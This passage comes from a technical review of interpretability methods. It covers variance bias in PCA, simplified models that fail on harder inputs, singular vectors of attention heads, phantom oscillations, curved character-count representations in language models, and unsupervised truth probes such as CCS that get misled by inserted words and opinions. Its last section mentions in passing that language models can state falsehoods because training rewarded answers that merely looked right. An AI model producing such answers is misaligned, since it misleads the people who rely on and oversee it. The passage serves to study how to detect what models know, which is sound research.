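The 2025 paper describes the biases as generally persisting under different optimisers and dropout, but that description omits the reversal with Adam. The more cautious conclusion is that variance depends on many details of training that have little to do with a feature's role, and that these often but not always favour simple features. An analyst therefore cannot correct for the effect by, for example, giving extra weight to complex features. It is also unclear how far the results apply to large models, since all of these networks were small and their tasks artificial. However, Lampinen and colleagues cite concurrent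 work that found broadly compatible patterns in image classifiers trained on natural photographs.

### Whether "bias" is the right word

One could object that nothing here is biased, because variance correctly measures how far each feature moves the activations, and that distance matters for robustness and later learning. The easy feature moves the activations further, and it takes a larger disturbance to flip the easy output. When the researchers trained new classifiers on the activations to predict a label that both features predicted equally well, the classifiers relied more on the easy feature if both were highly predictive.

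In the 2025 paper, Lampinen and colleagues are sympathetic to this objection but reply that people's inferences are biased whatever the representations are called. Their example is representational similarity analysis, a common way to compare a network with a brain, which measures whether pairs of inputs that evoke similar responses in one system also do so in the other. By this measure, a network trained on both features is very similar to one trained on the easy feature alone and very different from one trained on the hard feature alone, even though it computes both features and so should resemble both networks.

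According to the reply, which is convincing, the mistake is treating variance as a measure of importance. Ignoring variance altogether would be no better. The last hidden layer has 64 dimensions but feeds only two outputs, each of which depends on one weighted sum of the activations. At most two directions therefore affect the outputs, and an analyst who gave all 64 equal weight would mostly be studying noise.

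The same paper uses homomorphic encryption to show how little a system's representations can reveal about what it computes. Ordinary encryption makes data look meaningless without the key. A homomorphic scheme also lets a computer calculate with the data while they are still encrypted. Each step of the calculation produces an encrypted value that decrypts to exactly what the corresponding step would have produced on the original data. Such a system can carry out any algebraic calculation correctly, even though its designers chose the internal format to prevent anyone from reading it.

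A linear probe, PCA or a sparse autoencoder would presumably find nothing of interest in these encrypted values. The example shows that a system can compute with unreadable features, but it gives no reason to think trained networks do. Homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that similar computational demands may push brains and trained networks towards simpler formats.

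Their main recommendation is to start from behaviour. In the two-feature network, an analyst could easily notice that the top components don't explain one output, and then search for whatever controls it. This works less well for a system with a very wide range of behaviour, because the analyst needs a list of what the system does to notice what the components don't explain.

### Simplified models that fail on harder inputs

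If weakly represented features matter most in difficult cases, a model rebuilt from its top components could look accurate on familiar inputs and fail on unfamiliar ones. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) reports this pattern.

They trained two-layer transformers on strings of correctly nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and nesting up to 10 levels deep. The model has to predict which closing bracket comes next, so it must find the most recent bracket that is still open. It does this with an *attention head*, which computes one vector, the query, at the current position and another, the key, at each available position. The head then takes information mainly from positions whose keys match the query. The models were perfect on familiar bracket structures, nearly perfect on new structures, and about 75% accurate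 on more deeply nested strings.

Friedman and colleagues then simplified the second layer's attention head. They collected keys and queries from 1,000 training strings, applied singular value decomposition (equivalent to PCA if the data have mean zero), and projected all keys and queries onto the top few directions. With four directions, the simplified model made almost the same predictions as the original on familiar structures. On new structures, their predictions differed considerably, even though the original model was almost perfect there. A version with eight directions did better but still failed at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded.

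The top directions seem to capture coarse properties, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even. These may be enough for familiar strings, but the original model also uses finer distinctions when it generalises. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that their results may explain the failure. If harder inputs require more complex features, and those features have less variance, then keeping only the top components removes what the model needs. Nobody has directly measured whether this happened in the bracket models.

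Friedman and colleagues also tested a simplification that erred in the opposite direction. They replaced the head's graded attention with a rule that attends only to the best-matching position. The simplified model agreed well with the original on every test set except the deeply nested one, where it was slightly more accurate. Someone who relied on it would have overestimated how well the original handles deep nesting.

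The researchers repeated the exercise with four-layer models that predict the next character of computer code. They trained the models on Java and tested them on Java, JavaScript, PHP and Go. Simplified heads agreed with the originals more often on Java than on the other languages. The gap was largest for predictions that require precise tracking, such as closing a bracket or repeating a name from earlier in the code. Reducing one head from 64 directions to 16 lowered agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in other languages. That head appears to find an earlier occurrence of the current passage and copy what followed it. More deeply nested Java produced no visible gap, perhaps because the surrounding code contains other clues about which bracket comes next.

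Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that computing the directions from harder inputs as well might reduce some of these gaps. It would not help with a feature that varies little on every kind of input. Researchers should test any simplified model on inputs that differ from the ones used to build it, because neither high explained variance nor matching predictions on familiar data revealed the problem.

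### Evidence in favour of principal components

The top components still have some value. In the two-feature network, they correctly identified one of the two features the network computes. Several studies have also found that PCA or a related method does well against the available alternatives.

In *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues compared the principal components of AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, with its individual neurons. The most important components accounted for the network's function more completely than the most important neurons did, and a user study found that pictures of what the components respond to were easier to interpret. High variance was also a useful guide to importance in this network, since for most layers, deleting the highest-variance components reduced accuracy more than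 deleting the highest-variance neurons.

Neurons match visual concepts much better than arbitrary directions do. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) examined a late layer of AlexNet and counted how many distinct visual concepts had a unit that detected them. After a random rotation, which made each new "unit" a mixture of the old ones, the count fell by 80%. It is therefore more impressive that principal components beat neurons, although the two studies used different measures and trained AlexNet on different images.

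Unlike the AlexNet comparison, an earlier experiment had a list of true causes. In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) built a layer of 28 artificial edge detectors that differed in three known ways: the spacing of the edges they respond to most strongly (frequency), the angle of those edges, and whether the dark or the light side comes first (phase). They decomposed the layer's responses to photographs and generated images for points along each component. PCA found frequency and phase but missed angle, ICA found all three, and NMF found none.

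Dey and colleagues suspect that PCA missed the angle because its components must be perpendicular, a constraint that ICA lacks. In the first layer of InceptionV1, a trained image classifier, ICA found all seven properties they expected from earlier manual work, while PCA missed two. They judged every match by eye and warn that people notice the changes they hope to see. The result still suggests that some of PCA's failures are specific to PCA, and that another unsupervised method can succeed on the same activations.

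### When singular vectors of attention heads match features

Another way to avoid the variance problem is to decompose the network's weights instead of its activations. Weights determine which signals a part of the network reads, including those that vary little. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) works out when this should work for attention heads.

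The score that a head gives to a pair of tokens is rᵀΩs, where r is the activation at the query position, s the activation at the key position, and Ω a matrix of learned weights. Singular value decomposition rewrites the score as a sum:

rᵀΩs = σ₁(r·u₁)(v₁·s) + σ₂(r·u₂)(v₂·s) + …

Each term is large only if r has a component along u_k and s has one along v_k. Each pair of singular vectors therefore tests for a pair of features, one in each token.

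To compare singular vectors with known features, Franco and colleagues built a small model that represents 20 features in 10 dimensions and has a single attention head. They trained the head to attend whenever one chosen feature was present in the query token and another in the key token. Ω ended up with one large singular value, and its two singular vectors pointed along the two chosen features. In a larger model, all 20 feature pairs of interest matched singular vectors, in order of how strongly the head was trained to attend to each pair.

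Singular vectors are always perpendicular, so they can match the features only if the features are nearly perpendicular too. The model's features became nearly perpendicular during training because overlapping features interfere with one another and raise the reconstruction error. The match arose one pair at a time, starting with the most important.

Franco and colleagues also proved that when a head is trained to detect one pair of features, its singular vector is proportional to (XXᵀ)⁻¹x, where x is the feature it detects in the query token and X is the matrix of all features that can occur there. This vector points along x when the features spread evenly in all directions, but otherwise its direction can be quite different. For the earlier example, where u and v are 60 degrees apart, the formula gives a vector at right angles to v and 30 degrees away from u. That suits a head that has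 to detect a without reacting to b, but someone who took the singular vector for the direction of the cause would be 30 degrees off. If X is known, multiplying the singular vector by XXᵀ recovers the direction of x.

Franco and colleagues fixed the small model's features in increasingly uneven arrangements, up to roughly the unevenness they estimated for GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The singular vectors still matched the features fairly well, with an average cosine that stayed above 0.75.

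In real language models nobody knows the true features, so they tested a consequence of the match. If singular vectors match features, and a head attends to a token because of a few features, then a few terms of the sum should account for most of the attention. They found this in GPT-2 and Pythia-160M on sentences that the model has to complete with the correct one of two names. In the Pythia heads they examined, one to four terms were typically enough. This concentration developed during training and disappeared when they randomly rotated the singular vectors while keeping the singular values, so a few large singular values cannot explain it.

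The largest contributions often came from terms with some of the smallest singular values. Keeping only the top few directions of Ω would have discarded these terms, much as keeping two components discarded the hard feature in the two-feature network.

Franco and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence from real models is indirect. A few terms could also dominate if each singular vector represented a mixture of features that tend to occur together. Their theory mostly covers heads that detect fewer features than they have dimensions. When they gave the small model more features than dimensions, most singular vectors still matched a feature, but the less important features began to share vectors.

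## Wave-shaped components from one smoothly varying cause

A single cause can produce several principal components if it is a continuous quantity, such as time, a number or a position in a line of text. When neighbouring values of the quantity give similar activations, PCA returns a series of waves. The first component rises or falls once over the whole range, the second falls and then rises, and later ones oscillate faster. These waves appear even if nothing in the system oscillates and the network doesn't use the quantity. In some networks, though, they are the coordinates of a curve that the network uses in its calculations, and the two cases can look alike on a plot.

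### Why a circle gives sines and cosines

Suppose a quantity has n values spaced evenly around a circle, like the hours on a clock. Let x_t be the activation for value t minus the average activation, and let K be the table of dot products K_st = x_s·x_t. Each eigenvector of K lists, up to scale, the values one principal component takes at t = 1, 2, …, n, and its eigenvalue is proportional to that component's variance.

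Now suppose the similarity of two activations depends only on the distance between their values, so that K_st = k(s − t) and k(r) = k(−r). Multiplying K by a cosine that completes m cycles around the circle gives

Σ_s k(t − s)·cos(2πms/n) = λ_m·cos(2πmt/n)

with λ_m = Σ_r k(r)·cos(2πmr/n)

We can check this by writing s as t − r and expanding the cosine of the difference into a product of cosines plus a product of sines. The sine terms cancel because k is the same at r and −r. This leaves the original cosine times a constant, so the cosine is an eigenvector of K. The sine with m cycles is also an eigenvector, with the same eigenvalue. Physicists find the same result in models of matter. *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (Park, 2024) relates the components of any system that is uniform across a grid to waves over that grid.

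The derivation assumes only that similarity depends on distance. If similarity also falls off smoothly, the slow waves have the most variance. For example, if k is a bell curve with a standard deviation of one tenth of the circle, the two components with one cycle explain 55% of the variance, the two with two cycles 30%, and the two with three cycles 11%. Together, these six components explain 97% of the variance, although the activations depend on a single variable.

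The sine and cosine of each pair have equal variance, so PCA can return any two perpendicular axes in the plane they span. Where a component peaks is therefore arbitrary, and looking for a cause behind one member of the pair would be a mistake.

### Cosines from a random walk

A random walk produces the same kind of pattern by chance. At each step, a point moves by a random vector that doesn't depend on the earlier moves. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) worked out the walk's principal components for a space with many more dimensions than steps in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*.

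In such a space the random steps are almost perpendicular to one another. If each has length one, the dot product of two points on the walk is roughly the number of steps they share, so x_s·x_t ≈ min(s, t). The inverse of this table takes second differences, and after centring its eigenvectors satisfy, away from the ends of the walk,

2u_t − u_{t−1} − u_{t+1} = u_t/λ

The cosine u_t = cos(πkt/n) solves this equation for each whole number k, because cos(a − b) + cos(a + b) = 2·cos a·cos b. Its eigenvalue is

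λ_k = 1 / (2·[1 − cos(πk/n)]) ≈ n²/(π²k²)

The squared distances of the points from the origin add up to about n²/2. Subtracting the average position removes n²/3 of this and leaves n²/6. Dividing λ_k by that total gives the share of variance that the k-th component explains:

share_k = 6/(π²k²)

The first three principal components of a high-dimensional random walk explain about 61%, 15% and 7% of the variance, and the first 12 together explain about 95%. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated a walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, and the components closely matched the predicted cosines. The distribution of the steps hardly matters as long as they average zero and spread over many more directions than there are steps.

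Plotting two such components against each other gives a Lissajous curve, the path of a point whose horizontal and vertical positions each oscillate. The first and second components form a parabola, because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1. A reader could easily mistake the parabola for a process that moves away, turns and comes back.

The mean correlation coefficient does not detect this problem either. The first cosine correlates with time at 0.99 over the length of the walk, so an experimenter who listed time as the only known cause would report an almost perfect match, even though the other components contain 39% of the variance.

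Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein studied PCA plots of neural network training, where each point is the full set of weights at one step. A random walk would put 76% of its variance in the first two components, so finding most of the variance there, as earlier work on training had, doesn't by itself show that training moves within a plane. To compare the two directly, they recorded the weights of ResNet-50-v2, an image classifier with about 25 million of them, for 1,500 consecutive steps at the start, middle and end of training. They compressed each set of weights to 30,000 random combinations before applying PCA. The plots from the middle of training looked almost identical to those of a random walk. The main difference was that the first component had more variance than it would in a random walk, which they attribute to a steady drift in one direction.

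### Phantom oscillations in recordings

Shinn (2023) named these patterns in *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis*. As Dyer and Kording explain in their commentary on that paper, Shinn showed that PCA produces oscillating components from two properties common in brain recordings, neither of which requires the signals to oscillate. One is smoothness over time or space. The other is a small shift in timing between otherwise identical signals of limited duration.

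The effect of shifts follows from a short calculation in *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data*. Suppose every neuron responds with the same bell-shaped signal z(t), but neuron i has strength a_i and a small time shift τ_i. Its response is then

y_i(t) = a_i·z(t + τ_i) ≈ a_i·z(t) + a_i·τ_i·z′(t)

One component would describe all the neurons if there were no shifts. When there are shifts, PCA produces a second component shaped like the derivative z′, which has a peak and a trough. Larger shifts add a third component shaped like the second derivative, which has a trough between two peaks. The three components look like waves of increasing frequency.

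This pattern appears in the paper's own data, from a task in which an animal holds a touch stimulus in memory and then makes a decision. The second and third decision-related components closely resemble the first and second derivatives of the leading one. These extra components probably result from pooling neurons recorded in different sessions, since the onset of a response can vary by tenths of a second between sessions.

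Economists have the same problem with slowly changing series. *Spurious factors in data with local to unit roots* describes "factors" that appear to explain much of the variation shared by many series but only reflect how strongly each series correlates with its own past. Dyer and Kording cite a finding that even jPCA, a variant of PCA designed to find oscillating dynamics, can return rotations where none exist.

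### Null data with the same smoothness

A control that shuffles the order of the inputs can't detect a phantom wave, because PCA's results don't depend on that order. The shuffle leaves every direction and every variance share unchanged and only scrambles the plot of a component against time. If the original plot is smoother than the scrambled ones, this confirms only that the data were smooth. Shuffling each unit's values separately does change the components, because it destroys the correlations between units, but a random walk would also pass that test easily.

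A more useful null control keeps the smoothness and removes the structure being tested. One way is to shuffle the steps between successive activations and add them up again. The new path has the same step lengths, start and end as the original, but no longer has any consistent curve between the ends. Another way is to generate random curves in which nearby points are as similar as they are in the data.

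The comparison is informative only if the null data match the similarity of close neighbours and leave the other similarities free to vary. The table K fully determines PCA's components, so null data with the same K would have the same waves and variance shares as the real data, whatever produced the real data. When only the close neighbours are matched, an analyst can check whether the real components differ from the null components in frequency, variance or shape.

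Such departures are one reason not to dismiss every Lissajous curve. The second component of a steady random walk turns around halfway through the recording. If the observed turning point falls well before or after the middle, the process didn't wander at a constant rate, and the turn may mark a change of stage. One conjecture is that PCA tends to place this turning point at the midpoint of a system's development, which need not be the midpoint of the elapsed time. The extra variance in ResNet's first component is another example of a departure, noticeable only by comparison with the 61% of variance that a random walk's first component explains.

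### Circles in modular addition

In networks trained on clock arithmetic, the waves are part of a known calculation. In addition modulo 59, for example, sums wrap around at 59, so 40 + 30 = 11. The network receives two numbers and has to output their sum. It first looks up an *embedding* for each number, a vector that it learns during training. When plotted on their first two principal components, the embeddings form a circle.

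Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *From Neurons to Neutrons*, describe how the network uses the circle, drawing on earlier studies of such networks. It averages the two embeddings and gives an answer that depends on where the midpoint falls. With p numbers on a circle of radius one, and a and b at angles 2πa/p and 2πb/p, the midpoint is

cos(π(a − b)/p) · (cos(π(a + b)/p), sin(π(a + b)/p))

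The second factor is a direction that depends only on the sum a + b. The first factor can shorten or reverse the vector, so the midpoint lies somewhere on a line through the centre at the angle π(a + b)/p. Adding p to the sum rotates this line by half a circle, which leaves it unchanged, as clock arithmetic requires. If p is odd, the network can therefore divide the plane into thin slices and give each pair of opposite slices the same answer. Errors are most likely when a and b are almost opposite each other on the circle, because the midpoint is then close to the centre, where the slices are narrowest.

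To map the slices, the researchers chose points on a regular grid in the plane of the first two components, converted each point back to a full set of values and ran the rest of the network on it. Most of these points lie off the circle, which is necessary to rule out the kind of error in the earlier x + 2y example.

The network receives each number as a separate symbol, with no indication that 5 is closer to 6 than to 40, so the smoothness of the input cannot explain this circle. Any order among the embeddings has to come from training. The two components are the sine and cosine of one angle, so a check with the number as its only known cause should score the plane they span as a unit.

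Kitouni and colleagues state that the slices fully explain the network's solution. This claim can only apply to the network in their picture, because they also note that networks trained on simple arithmetic may learn different algorithms, sometimes several at once, depending on their initial weights and training settings.

### A helix in nuclear data

*From Neurons to Neutrons* mainly studies a network trained on the properties of atomic nuclei. The network's inputs are the number of protons Z (1 to 118) and the number of neutrons N (0 to 178), each with a learned embedding. It predicts up to ten quantities for 3,363 nuclei, including the binding energy that holds a nucleus together. The embeddings of successive numbers form a helix when projected onto their first three principal components.

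Kitouni and colleagues knew about the work on phantom oscillations and gave two arguments that their components are meaningful. The first is that a few components are enough to recover most of the network's accuracy. When they rebuilt the activations from the first k components, the error in the predicted binding energy fell quickly as k grew.

This shows that the top components carry information the network depends on, but phantom waves would pass the same test. Suppose each number's embedding were a point on a smooth random curve, and later layers decoded the number from it. The first few waves would reproduce the curve without its fine detail. The network could still make any prediction that changes gradually with the number, even though no single wave corresponded to anything in physics.

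Their second argument is that the components have richer structure than phantom oscillations do. In a phantom series, each component has its own frequency, and slower waves explain more variance. The embeddings of proton numbers also show a split between even and odd numbers. This split is much better evidence, because a pattern that alternates at every step is the fastest possible wave and would explain the least variance in a phantom series. The split also has a physical reason, since the standard formula for binding energy includes a pairing term that depends on whether Z and N are even or odd.

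The first three components of a random walk are cos θ, cos 2θ and cos 3θ, which together trace a twisted curve that could be mistaken for one turn of a helix. A true helix has one component that rises steadily and two that oscillate at the same frequency, a quarter of a cycle apart. An analyst can tell the two curves apart by counting the cycles in the second and third components, which match only for the helix. A helix with several turns also skips the slowest waves in the usual order.

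The researchers' best evidence for the helix comes from a separate experiment in the paper, in which they fitted an ideal helix to the embeddings, changed one of its parameters at a time and recorded the network's predictions. Lengthening the helix shifted the predicted binding energies by a constant, which resembles the effect of the formula's volume term. Increasing its radius sharpened the downward arcs in the predictions, an effect they tentatively link to the term for unequal numbers of protons and neutrons. This evidence is weakened because they fitted the helix to the part of the plot that looked most like one. Repeating the procedure on smooth random curves would show how often selecting the most helical part produces a convincing helix.

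### Counting characters in a line

Language models learn to break lines in fixed-width text. A model receives text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, so its input doesn't directly give the length of a line. The model has to add up the characters in the current line, work out the line width from earlier lines and determine whether the next word will fit. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published by Anthropic in October 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

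The researchers took ordinary prose, removed the line breaks and inserted new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters, in steps of 5. The known cause is the number of characters since the last break. By the third line, the model predicted breaks in the right places with high probability at every width.

A linear probe predicted the count from the activations after layer 1 with an R² of 0.985, but the model does not seem to store the count simply as a longer or shorter vector along a single direction. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer 2 activations for each count from 1 to 150 and applied PCA to the 150 averages. Six components explained 95% of the variance. The averages form a curve like a helix on the first three components and a more complicated twist on the next three.

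The 95% is less informative than it looks. It refers to the differences between averages, and averaging removes any variation in the activations unrelated to the count. Smoothness alone would also produce a similar figure. Six components explain 97% of the variance for the bell-curve similarity on a circle and 91% for a random walk.

The averages also show a less expected pattern, which the researchers call *ringing*. Averages for nearby counts are similar, but as the counts get further apart, the similarity turns negative and then positive again. In a random walk, it turns negative and stays negative. Gurnee and colleagues reproduced the ringing by arranging 150 vectors around a circle so that each was similar only to its neighbours, then keeping the five best dimensions. They also reproduced it in a simulation of 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, where near neighbours attracted each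 other and all other pairs repelled. They attribute the ringing to packing many distinguishable values into few dimensions.

A rippled curve in about six dimensions keeps neighbouring counts apart while using relatively few dimensions. In one dimension, 150 counts would require either a huge range of vector lengths or very small gaps between neighbours. Using 150 perpendicular dimensions would leave less room for other information.

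### Six components, ten latents or one curve

Gurnee and colleagues also decomposed the activations with a crosscoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder that covers several layers at once, with ten million latents. Ten of them followed the character count. Each was active over a limited range, such as 35 to 55 characters or 45 to 65, and the ranges grew wider at higher counts. Usually two were active at a time. The activations rebuilt from these ten latents formed a curve close to the real one, with slight kinks where a latent's direction lies.

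PCA and the crosscoder therefore split the same cause differently. Each principal component varies over the whole range of counts, whereas each latent covers one stretch of it. The latents are easier to label, but no single one gives the count. They would also score poorly on the mean correlation coefficient, because a latent that is active only in the middle of the range has almost no linear correlation with the count, even if it marks that stretch reliably.

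The number of components in either list is weak evidence of the number of causes. A method that follows the data's shape can give a better estimate in simple cases. Dyer and Kording mention isomap, which measures distances along the data instead of straight across it and would reduce their dinosaur outline to a single line. Such a method would presumably also arrange the average activations by count, although individual activations are noisier. Logistic probes trained to predict the exact count had a root mean square error of about five characters.

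The researchers call the many small pieces that a sparse dictionary produces a "complexity tax" on the explanation, and describing the curve instead reduces it. But they found the curve by using the latents. Their earlier attempts with probes and interventions made little progress, partly because they had trained the probes on quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a blend of token position and line width. Describing a curve also takes much more work and is straightforward only when somebody already knows the variable and can measure it.

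Others have since found similar patterns in open models. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* applied the same set-up to 1,000 web documents wrapped at 150 characters and found latents with hill-shaped responses to position. Automatically generated labels often failed to describe the role of these latents in counting. A labelling system that looks at the words on which a latent is active would have trouble, because those words share only their distance from the last line break.

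### Moving the count along the curve

Gurnee and colleagues first tested whether the model uses the curve by deleting the top components of the averages from an early layer. Prediction became much worse when the next token was a line break and changed little otherwise. Deleting the same number of random dimensions was a weak baseline, since a few random directions out of thousands contain very little of the variance. The difference between line breaks and other tokens is more convincing, because a general disturbance would have harmed both. Other features might share the deleted dimensions, but the researchers think this is unlikely here because a count is present at almost every token, which leaves little room for sharing.

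They then changed the count without deleting it. One of their test sentences breaks off 42 characters into a line of at most 50, just before the word "aluminum", which doesn't fit. The intervention replaced the average activation for the true count with the average for another count c:

new activation = old activation − μ_42 + μ_c

They applied this at three early layers to the last two tokens, giving the second-to-last token a count six characters lower so that the two stayed consistent. Changing only the six-dimensional part of the activation was enough to alter whether the model broke the line, an effect that changing a phantom or an unused by-product would not have.

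Because the representation is curved, such an intervention has to follow the curve. The midpoint of the straight line between the averages for 20 and 100 characters need not be the average for 60. An experimenter who pushed activations along one principal component or one latent would soon reach points that correspond to no count, and might wrongly conclude that the model ignores the component.

The researchers also found attention heads that compare the current count with the width of earlier lines, a comparison that depends on the count being represented in several dimensions. In the activations, the directions for a count and a line width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. After a head's learned weights transform them, each count lines up almost perfectly (a cosine near 1) with a line width slightly larger than itself. The head therefore attends strongly to the previous line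 break when the current line is nearly full. A random head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern.

This comparison would not work if the count were stored along one direction. The head scores a match by a dot product, which for two single numbers is their product, so the score grows with both numbers instead of peaking when they are close. If the counts lie on a curve, the head can rotate one set of positions until it matches the other at a fixed offset. Several heads use different offsets, so together they give a finer estimate of the characters remaining than any one head could.

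Moving the activation along the curve can't show whether the model works with six coordinates, ten latents or a position on a curve. Telling these apart would require activations off the curve, as on the grid for modular addition. The analysis of the attention heads also helps, because it uses the model's weights as well as the activations that the data produce.

### When the curve matters and when repairing it helps

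A curve can be present before it affects the output, and even when it does, the output may also depend on other things. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* followed a small transformer as it learned to break lines of one fixed width. An ordered curve for the character count emerged abruptly, at about the time the model began to predict breaks accurately. Deleting the dimensions that represent the count had no effect early in training, but their influence on the task grew as training continued. Repeating the same deletion at different stages of training can therefore provide a control within a single network.

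In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) averaged the layer 5 activations of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, for each count from 1 to 150. Three components explained 96.8% of the variance of these averages. They would explain 83% for a random walk, so the curve is smoother than a random walk, though other smooth null data could match it. Two of the components rotate with the count and the third rises almost steadily, as in a helix. Deleting these three dimensions greatly increased the model's error in placing line breaks, while deleting three random dimensions had almost no effect.

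So far the result agrees with the study of Claude. But Todd and colleagues then tried to improve the helix by training a small set of additional weights to move the activations closer to an ideal helix, without training the model on correct line breaks. The average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3. Ordinary training on the line breaks reduced it to 4.6.

When the researchers replaced the helix part of the original model's activations with the improved version, the error only fell to 12.9. Copying a different low-dimensional part of the activations, or activations from later layers, recovered much of the improvement. Training on the helix must therefore have changed something else that matters for the task. The deletion experiment shows that the model needs those three dimensions, but not that noise in them causes its mistakes.

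A second task gave the same result with different waves. The model answered questions such as which month comes four months after June, with offsets of up to 95 months. Earlier work had found that Llama adds the numbers in the ordinary way, using waves with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, rather than the circle of period 12 that one would expect. These waves are unlikely to be artifacts of smooth variation. A wave of period 2 separates odd numbers from even ones, like the split in the nuclear embeddings, and an analyst who kept only the smoothest components would discard it.

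The original model answered 36.3% of the 1,074 questions correctly. Training that only sharpened the waves raised this to 73.3%, slightly more than the 71.9% from training on correct answers. Copying the sharpened waves into the original model gave 37.3%, and copying the same number of random dimensions did no better or worse. Copying the 16 directions in which the trained and original activations differed most recovered most of the gain.

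Todd and colleagues also cite several studies that trace these curved representations to symmetries and correlations in the training text. This complicates the distinction between phantoms and real structure. If how often two months or two numbers occur together depends mainly on how far apart they are, the derivation for the circle applies to the text itself, and a network that learns those statistics may acquire a circle before it uses the circle in any calculation.

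## Random words and stated opinions inserted into prompts

In the line-breaking studies, researchers could check what a component tracked by counting characters. Unsupervised methods would be more valuable for properties that people can't always check, such as whether a statement is true. A language model may produce falsehoods because it imitates human errors, or because its training rewarded answers that merely looked right, even if its activations distinguish true statements from false ones. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) searched for a direction that separates true statements from false ones, without using labels for which were true. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) added random words and invented opinions to the prompts, and found that the methods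 often detected these instead of truth.

### Contrast pairs and the CCS loss

The method starts from questions with two possible answers. The experimenter writes each question twice, once followed by "Yes" (x⁺) and once by "No" (x⁻), to form a *contrast pair*. For example, "Are cats mammals? Yes" is true and "Are cats mammals? No" is false. The experimenter then runs the model on both texts and records its activation at the last token of each.

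The most obvious difference between the two activations comes from the final word. To remove it, Burns and colleagues normalised the activations by subtracting the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation and the average "No" activation from every "No" activation.

*Contrast-consistent search* (CCS) then trains a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activation and converts it to a number p(x) between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that text x is true. The training minimises the average over all pairs of

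[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its opposite. A classifier that always returned 0.5 would make this term zero, so the second term, the confidence loss, penalises any pair in which neither probability is close to 0. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a total loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, whereas two probabilities of 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

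CCS answers a question by averaging p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) and choosing "Yes" if the result is above 0.5. The loss doesn't determine which of the two groups of answers is true. Burns and colleagues tried both assignments and kept the more accurate one, so the reported accuracy can't fall below 50%.

They also tested a simpler method based on PCA. It takes the difference between the two normalised activations of each pair, finds the first principal component of these differences, and sorts the questions by the sign of their value on it. The reasoning is that once the effect of the final word is gone, the two texts differ mainly in that one is true and the other false. This method does not use probabilities or logical consistency.

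On average over ten datasets and five models, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly and the PCA method 70.1%. The models' own answers were correct 67.2% of the time, after an adjustment that made both answers equally common. Logistic regression trained on the correct answers, a supervised probe, reached 83.7%. (Burns and colleagues tested a sixth model but left it out of the averages because its training had included nine of the ten datasets.)

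The most encouraging result came from UnifiedQA, a question-answering model. When Burns and colleagues put incorrectly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of the model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model's activations therefore seem to contain information about the correct answer even when its output is wrong. However, a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect on the models' behaviour, so the unfamiliar format, rather than the false answers, may have lowered the accuracy.

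Burns and colleagues argued for CCS on the grounds that truth satisfies rules of logical consistency that few other features in a language model are likely to satisfy. PCA ignores these rules and was only about one percentage point less accurate than CCS, which casts doubt on how much the rules contributed. Farquhar and colleagues later found that CCS and PCA gave the same answers more often than two independent classifiers of the same accuracy would.

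### "Banana", "Shed" and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues tested the methods by adding a second known cause. They inserted a binary property into the prompts, chose its value independently of the correct answer, and scored each classifier against both the correct answer and the inserted property. A method that finds truth should score high on the first and at chance on the second.

They used Chinchilla-70B, T5-11B and T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5-11B trained to follow instructions. The questions came from IMDb (whether a film review is positive or negative), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and DBpedia (which of two topics a text is about). They compared a supervised probe with CCS, the PCA method and k-means, which sorts the pair differences into two clusters. They ran each method from 50 random starting points.

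In the first experiment, half of the prompts ended with the word "Banana" and the other half with "Shed". On IMdb reviews with Chinchilla, all three unsupervised methods classified sentiment accurately with ordinary prompts, but their accuracy fell to 50% with the added words. PCA and k-means instead sorted the prompts accurately by the inserted word. CCS results depended on the random starting point, and many runs identified the word with 100% accuracy.

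The effect varied by model and dataset. On DBpedia, Chinchilla's activations still varied most with the correct choice, so PCA and k-means did well, while CCS sometimes found the correct choice and sometimes the inserted word. T5-FLAN-XXL was less affected, perhaps because it was trained on instructions. With T5-11B on DBpedia, every unsupervised method scored near chance, although the supervised probe solved the task.

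The second experiment inserted a randomly chosen opinion into each prompt. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then stated that she thought the review was positive or negative. With Chinchilla on IMDb, all three methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict the review's actual sentiment. A classifier that perfectly follows a random opinion is right about the review half the time. One mention of the opinion was enough to produce this result in Chinchilla and T5-11B, while T5-FLAN-XXL needed several. The pattern was similar on the other datasets.

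The method was supposed to find the truth even where the text would naturally continue with a falsehood. Finding Alice's opinion instead is therefore a failure, even if everyone copies her and her opinion is the best guess about what the next speaker in the text will answer.

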